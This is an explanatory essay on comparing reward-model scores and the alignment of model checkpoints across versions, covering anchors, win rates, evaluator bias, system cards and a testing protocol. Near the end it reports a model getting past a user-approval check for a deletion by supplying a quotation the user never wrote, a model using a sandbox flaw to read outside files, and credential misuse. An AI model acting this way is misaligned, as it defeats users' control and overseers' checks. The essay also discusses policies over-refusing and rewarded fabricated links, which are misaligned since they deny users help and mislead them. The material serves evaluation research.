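Two details of Meta's training show how a scale can change without any change in people's preferences. Labellers recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and Meta subtracted a margin, larger for clearer preferences, from the score gap in the loss:

loss = −log σ(chosen score − rejected score − margin)

Without a margin, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. With a margin of 1, the gap has to reach 2 points for the same loss, so the reward model learns wider gaps from the same preference labels. Scores from two versions trained with different margins would therefore need converting even if the labels were identical.

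Meta also treated any answer with a safety score below 0.15 as potentially unsafe. On its test data, 89% of the answers below this cut-off were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. A developer who replaces the safety model shouldn't keep 0.15 without checking it. With labelled answers, they can choose a new cut-off below which 89% of answers are unsafe. This is more reliable than a linear conversion because it doesn't require the two score distributions to have the same shape.

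### Choosing and renewing anchors

Anchors can stop being informative as policies improve. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied a related problem in benchmarks that rank language models by comparing each with the same anchor model. They tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so the results on those prompts did not help rank the others. Mid-strength anchors usually gave more accurate rankings. The problem is probably milder for anchor sets made of fixed answers with numerical scores, because a score holds more information than a win or a loss.

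An anchor set made up mostly of easy pairs can still hide changes in how reward models rank answers. Suppose 80% of the pairs contain a good answer and an obviously bad one, and two reward model versions agree on all of them. In the remaining 20%, both answers are good, and the versions disagree on 40% of these pairs. The overall disagreement is only 8%, but if the current policy writes only good answers, the versions disagree on 40% of the relevant pairs. Developers should report disagreement separately for easy and hard pairs.

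Anchors that score far below the current policy's answers also make conversions inaccurate. In the linear example, each point on the new scale is worth half a point on the old one. If we estimate 0.55 from the anchors instead of 0.5, converting a new score of 3.4 gives an error of only 0.1, but converting a score of 11.4 gives an error of 0.5. The error grows with the distance from the anchors' mean, so it is largest for the best-scoring checkpoints.

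For judges that worked normally, Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough to reach the same diagnosis as the full set of 48 at least 94% of the time, provided the anchors included both sound and flawed proposals. Of the random samples of eight anchors, 62% lacked one of the two kinds. Converting scores requires far more precision than diagnosis, though, and their conversions fitted to 24 anchors failed. For reward models, scoring a few hundred anchors takes little compute, and human labels are the main expense.

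Each time developers replace the reward model, they should add recent answers from the current policy to the anchor set and keep the original anchors as a separate group. Both versions have to score the new anchors while the old one still runs, or those anchors can't connect the two scales. Human labels can also become outdated. Li points out that if people's idea of a good answer changes, the gap between the reward model's scores and the labels on the anchors will grow even if the model is still right by today's standard. Having people relabel a sample of the anchors from time to time would reveal this.

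Converting scores through a chain of versions lets errors build up. If each conversion makes scores 0.05 points too high, scores carried through nine conversions will be 0.45 points too high. Developers who keep the weights of every reward model can avoid this by scoring new answers directly with the first version, and they can compare its scores with the latest version's without any conversion in between.

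## Comparing the alignment of two checkpoints

Rescoring two checkpoints' answers with one reward model removes the need to convert scores between versions, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the checkpoint with the higher score. In the fullest early test of this, Bai and colleagues saved policies at several points in training, had crowdworkers compare them, and expressed both the workers' choices and the reward model's predictions as Elo leads over the starting policy. The workers preferred the trained policies to the starting one, but by much less than the reward model had predicted.

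### Why the scores overstated the gains

Bai and colleagues suspected three causes. The first was that people and the reward model had evaluated different conversations. Each crowdworker chatted with two checkpoints at once, picked one of their two answers at every turn and continued from there, so the two checkpoints wrote the whole AI side of the conversation. For the reward model's predictions, each checkpoint wrote only one answer, at the end of a conversation that other models had written.

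Score gaps may not be additive, so the predicted lead over the starting policy can be too large even if the gaps between successive checkpoints are accurate. The reward model may also overrate the trained policy's answers.

To separate these causes, the team compared four measurements, each of which changes one thing from the row above:

| Measurement | Conversations | Judge | What goes into the Elo lead |
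|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | Held-out prompts | Reward model | Mean scores |
| Mean score on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' chats | Reward model | Mean scores |
| Reward model's choices | Crowdworkers' chats | Reward model | Which answer scores higher |
| Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers' chats | People | Which answer people picked |

Switching to the crowdworkers' chats removed much of the discrepancy. Replacing mean scores with the reward model's choices made little difference, which suggests that the size of the score gaps was not the main problem. The rest of the discrepancy came from differences between the reward model's choices and people's.

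It is less clear why the conversations mattered so much. The held-out prompts resembled those the policy had trained on, so the policy may have learned behaviors that worked better on such prompts than in live chats. The live format may also narrow the differences between checkpoints, because the weaker checkpoint often continues a conversation that the stronger one has partly written. Either way, a developer who scores checkpoints only on prompts like the training prompts will probably overestimate the improvement users see.

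### A mean gap is not a win rate

People compare responses one prompt at a time, so the win rate depends on how the score gaps are spread across prompts as well as on their mean. Increasing the gap on one prompt from 2 to 4 doubles its contribution to the mean but raises the win rate on that prompt only from 88% to 98%.

All the cases in this table have a mean gap of exactly 1:

| Gap between the later and the earlier checkpoint | Predicted win rate for the later one |
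|---|---|
| +1 on every prompt | 73% |
| +2 on half, 0 on half | 69% |
| +4 on half, −2 on half | 55% |
| +9 on a fifth, −1 on the rest | 42% |
| +2 on nine tenths, −8 on a tenth | 79% |

If the later checkpoint improves a lot on a fifth of the prompts and gets slightly worse on the rest, it has the higher mean score, but people would prefer the earlier checkpoint overall. In the last row, the later checkpoint wins easily overall but does terribly on a tenth of the prompts, and the win rate counts each terrible answer as an ordinary loss. That tenth may matter more for alignment than all the other prompts, so developers should publish the spread of the gaps along with the win rate.

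The same arithmetic affects the interpretation of the last step in Bai and colleagues' comparison. Choosing by reward model score always selects the higher-scoring answer, however small its lead, while people's choices vary. Suppose the later checkpoint scores 2 higher than the earlier one on five eighths of the prompts and 2 lower on the rest. The mean gap of 0.5 converts to a lead of 87 Elo points, and choosing by score gives almost the same lead, 89 points. But if the reward model is perfectly calibrated, people will choose the later checkpoint 59.5% of the time, a lead of only 67 points. The crowdworkers would then appear to disagree with the reward model even though its scores predicted their choices correctly. Some of the remaining shortfall in the experiment may have arisen this way. Averaging the predicted win rates over the crowdworkers' chats would have shown how much.

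### Reward models that favour certain systems

Correct averaging doesn't remove the error if the reward model systematically overrates one of the two checkpoints. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of bias using Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better answer. The site calculates an Elo rating for each system from these votes.

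Zhu and colleagues had five reward models score many systems' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. Systems with higher Arena ratings generally got higher average scores. One exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, which sometimes outscored systems that Arena users rated far higher. When the researchers scored all 228 systems in the AlpacaEval collection, many small preference-trained models ranked near the top.

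That is a concern when comparing checkpoints from one training run, since the later checkpoint has had more preference training. If a reward model scores the habits produced by such training too highly, it will tend to favour the later checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suspect that common training methods or shared datasets cause the bias. A policy is linked even more closely to the reward model that grades it if it was trained directly against that model.

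They measured the bias by comparing two win rates for a pair of systems. One comes from the Arena ratings. The other is the average, over prompts, of the win rates that the reward model's score gaps predict. Their Mismatch Degree is

|reward model's win rate − Arena win rate| / max(Arena win rate, 1 − Arena win rate)

If Arena users prefer a system 45% of the time and the reward model predicts 80%, the Mismatch Degree is 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. The researchers then looked for a single offset to add to all the overrated system's scores so that its average predicted win rate matched the Arena figure. With an offset of −1.5, an answer that had led by 1 point would lose, while one that had led by 3 would still win. They applied the offset to pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts, worked out the new winners, and trained the reward model on the relabeled pairs.

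As a control, each reward model was also trained on the same pairs without the offset. The last three columns show average accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Before | Trained without offset | Trained with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
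| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The offset itself added between 0 and 1.5 points. The largest gain was on Skywork's chat prompts, where accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.9%. But three of the five corrected reward models did worse than the originals on the benchmark's hard pairs.

Accuracy is a secondary concern when comparing checkpoints, and the evidence here is more encouraging. After the correction, Skywork's predicted win rates among 24 systems moved closer to the Arena's. They also moved closer for comparisons with two systems not used in the correction, so the reward model had learned something more general than to give one system lower scores.

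Some of what it learned may be wrong, though. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often afterwards. Arena ratings don't show that people dislike emojis, but the offset penalises everything typical of the overrated system, including qualities people may like.

A single offset also can't account for differences between types of prompt. For Skywork, the Mismatch Degree ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. A comparison on mostly factual questions would therefore favour the overrated system more than a comparison on mostly mathematics. Fitting a separate offset for each type raised RM-Bench accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%.

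Unreleased checkpoints have no Arena rating, but developers can run the same check with their own human comparisons. Suppose the reward model predicts that the later checkpoint will win 70% of the time, but people choose it 60% of the time. If the score gap is the same on every prompt, the later checkpoint's scores are 0.44 points too high relative to the earlier one's. That figure is useful for comparing these two checkpoints, but developers shouldn't apply it to a third, whose responses may have different tendencies.

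### When one behaviour improves and another declines

An average can also rise while the system gets worse at something people care about. Bai and colleagues trained their policies to be both helpful and harmless, two goals that often conflict. A reward model they trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on the other.

This conflict led early policies to keep recommending therapy. The team plotted scores separately for the two kinds of prompt and found that the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. They concluded that they had overoptimised harmlessness and probably underoptimised helpfulness.

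The data collection made this likely. A policy can score well on harmful requests by recognising them and refusing, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Crowdworkers also picked the more harmful answer at each turn, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. The reward model was therefore trained on few examples of sophisticated responses, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

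An invented example shows what a total would have hidden:

| | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | Mean, equal mix | Mean, 80% helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.96 |

The later checkpoint looks much better with an equal mix of prompts and slightly worse with mostly helpfulness prompts. Neither total shows that the model has become less helpful. If 2.4 is also near the top of the range in the preference data, the rise in harmlessness most needs checking by people, and it also has the largest effect on the total.

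### What developers say in system cards

Developers publish a system card or model card with a new model to describe its tests. Scores on the automated tests in these cards, like reward model scores, may not be comparable across versions, because developers change both the tests and the models that grade them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model puts each tested model through about 4,100 sessions of simulated scenarios. A judge then grades the transcripts on several dozen qualities, including ones that have little to do with the scenario, so the absolute grades depend on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic calls these grades "valuable primarily for comparing models". In this audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5 and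 less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

The same card shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. One classifier flagged episodes of credential misuse, in which a model uses or searches for passwords and keys it shouldn't have. It flagged no episodes from Mythos 5.1 on a fixed set of training tasks that went back to the oldest models in the comparison. On the model's full mix of training tasks, which included newer ones, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. Comparing that figure with an older model's rate on the older tasks, which was below 0.01%, would suggest a sharp rise in credential misuse, but the difference in tasks may account for all of it.

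Anthropic deals with this by reporting results on shared tasks where it can. For its charts of rewarded cheating and of false reports about completed work, it used the same judge for every model. It doesn't compare rates of attempted cheating between models trained on different tasks, because those rates depend heavily on the tasks.

The judge in Anthropic's automated behavioral audit changes between releases, so equal grades in two cards needn't mean equal behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself as investigators and judges. Before that, it had always used a variant of the previous frontier model with reduced guardrails. For the Mythos 5.1 audit, the judge was Mythos 5. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic usefully tied its alignment claim to one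 test and to particular competitors, calling the model its most aligned to date "on our automated behavioral audit" and naming the models it had surpassed.

Judges also differ in how much they favour their own model family. *Section 4b*, another part of the third-party summary, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview raised their grades by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was also slightly lenient in this way. This bias would distort a comparison between two Claude models less than one between Claude and another company's model, because both Claude models would benefit from it.

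Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) both state that their safety results come from improved evaluations and are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. The earlier *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* has a similar warning about capability benchmarks. Both 2026 cards give the change from the previous model instead of absolute safety scores. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the text safety measure rose by 1.17 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash (lower is better), and the multilingual measure fell by 0.48.

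Reporting the change is sensible, but readers can't add up the changes across cards, because each card may use a different version of the test. The tables also lack margins of error. Google DeepMind concludes that the two Flash models perform similarly, and adds that manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. If false positives are that common, a one-point difference may be due as much to the grader as to the model.

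Small errors in a card can also obscure what was compared. The table for Gemini 3.7 Flash compares it with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but a footnote about the tone measure names Gemini 3 Flash, which is probably leftover text. Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the card described a grading change that hadn't yet been applied to the published scores. The correction concerned a capability benchmark, but a similar mistake in an alignment test could lead readers to attribute a change in the model to a new grader.

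The threshold a model is tested against can also change. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for rewriting its upper threshold for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the critic argues that it raised the threshold, so a model below the new one might still have reached the old one.

### A protocol for comparing two checkpoints

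The following procedure deals with these problems in order:

1. **Use the same prompts.** Choose them before seeing any scores, and make them resemble what users will ask, including long conversations. Keep the sampling settings the same too. Bai and colleagues found that people liked their trained policies' answers better without top-p sampling, which limits each word to the most probable candidates.
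2. **Use one frozen scorer.** It should be a reward model that neither checkpoint trained against. Record its exact version and keep all the answers.
3. **Compare answers in pairs.** Subtract the earlier checkpoint's score from the later one's on each prompt, convert the gap to a win rate, and then average. Pairing also saves effort. If the two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, a comparison on separate prompts needs five times as many prompts per checkpoint to estimate the mean gap as precisely.
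4. **Add an independent second scorer.** Choose one with different pretraining and different preference data. If the two disagree about which checkpoint is better, settle the question with human labels. If they agree, they may still share an error.
5. **Collect fresh human labels on the newest answers.** Have people compare the two checkpoints on a random sample of the prompts. Draw a second sample from the later checkpoint's highest-scoring answers, where exploitation of the reward model is most likely, and report it separately so that it doesn't distort the overall win rate.
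6. **Report each behaviour separately.** Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty each need their own result, with enough labels to detect a decline that would matter.
7. **Calculate uncertainty by prompt.** Several answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts.

Developers also need a rule for ties in the human labels. Suppose that in 100 comparisons people prefer the later checkpoint 45 times, prefer the earlier one 25 times and are unsure 30 times. Bai and colleagues dropped unsure comparisons, which would give a win rate of 64%. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win, which would give 60%. Developers can use either rule if they state it and apply it to every checkpoint.

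Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent can make noise look like progress. Suppose each checkpoint answers each of 200 prompts ten times, which gives 2,000 score gaps between the checkpoints. The true gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, and repeated answers to one prompt add noise with a standard deviation of 1. If all 2,000 gaps are treated as independent, the margin of error on the mean gap is 0.08. If the gaps are first averaged within each prompt, leaving 200 data points, it is 0.21. A mean gap of 0.15 would look like a clear improvement under the first calculation, but under the second the true gap could easily be zero.

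Testing behaviours separately can also produce false alarms. If a developer tests 40 behaviours at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has changed, about two will appear to have changed. The developer should name the most important behaviours in advance and repeat any surprising result on new prompts.

How much of the protocol a developer needs depends on the claim:

| Claim about the later checkpoint | Evidence it needs |
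|---|---|
| This reward model scores it higher | The same prompts, one frozen scorer, and a margin of error calculated by prompt |
| People prefer it | Fresh human comparisons with the earlier checkpoint, by people like the intended users |
| People prefer it 60% of the time | The same comparisons, with a stated rule for ties and a margin of error |
| It is more helpful and no less harmless | Separate human results, precise enough to rule out a meaningful decline in harmlessness |
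| It is better aligned than last year's release | Both models rerun on the current test with the current grader |
| It is more honest | Answers checked against facts, and reports checked against records of what the model did |
| It rarely takes a dangerous action | Very large targeted tests, and monitoring of real use |

Failing to find a difference between two checkpoints is weak evidence that the later one behaves no worse. If people prefer the later checkpoint's answers to harmful requests in 48 of 100 comparisons, the true rate could be from about 38% to 58%.

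### Behaviour that raters cannot see

A reward model can pass every test of stability and calibration and still reward bad behaviour, because its standard is the raters' choices. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would score answers with made-up links higher.

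The reward models also made such mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The other answer was a fluent explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. Anthropic's researchers had written it, so it was unlike the answers the reward models had trained on, but a policy rewarded for sounding helpful could well learn to write something similar.

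Suppose an earlier checkpoint invents a source in 5% of its answers and a later one in 15%, but the later one writes better. People who don't check sources prefer the later one 60% of the time, and the reward model correctly predicts this rate. More labels from the same people would only confirm their preference. Someone has to look up the sources to find the decline in honesty.

The problem grows when models act on a user's behalf, since raters may see only the final report. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had got past a check that required the user's approval for a deletion. The model did this by supplying a quotation the user had never written. A person who saw only that the experiment went ahead might have been satisfied.

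Such cases were rare, at less than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, a comparison with 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and it takes about 30,000 answers to reach a 95% chance. Mean scores don't help detect the behaviour either, because if one answer in every 10,000 scores 10 points too low, the mean changes by only 0.001.

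Rare behaviour can also make two releases look different when they aren't. An outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block access to other files. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside it. The partner searched the earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test, so the fault was not new. Opus 5 took the test only after the partner had fixed the flaw, so Anthropic has no evidence of what it would have done with the flaw still there.
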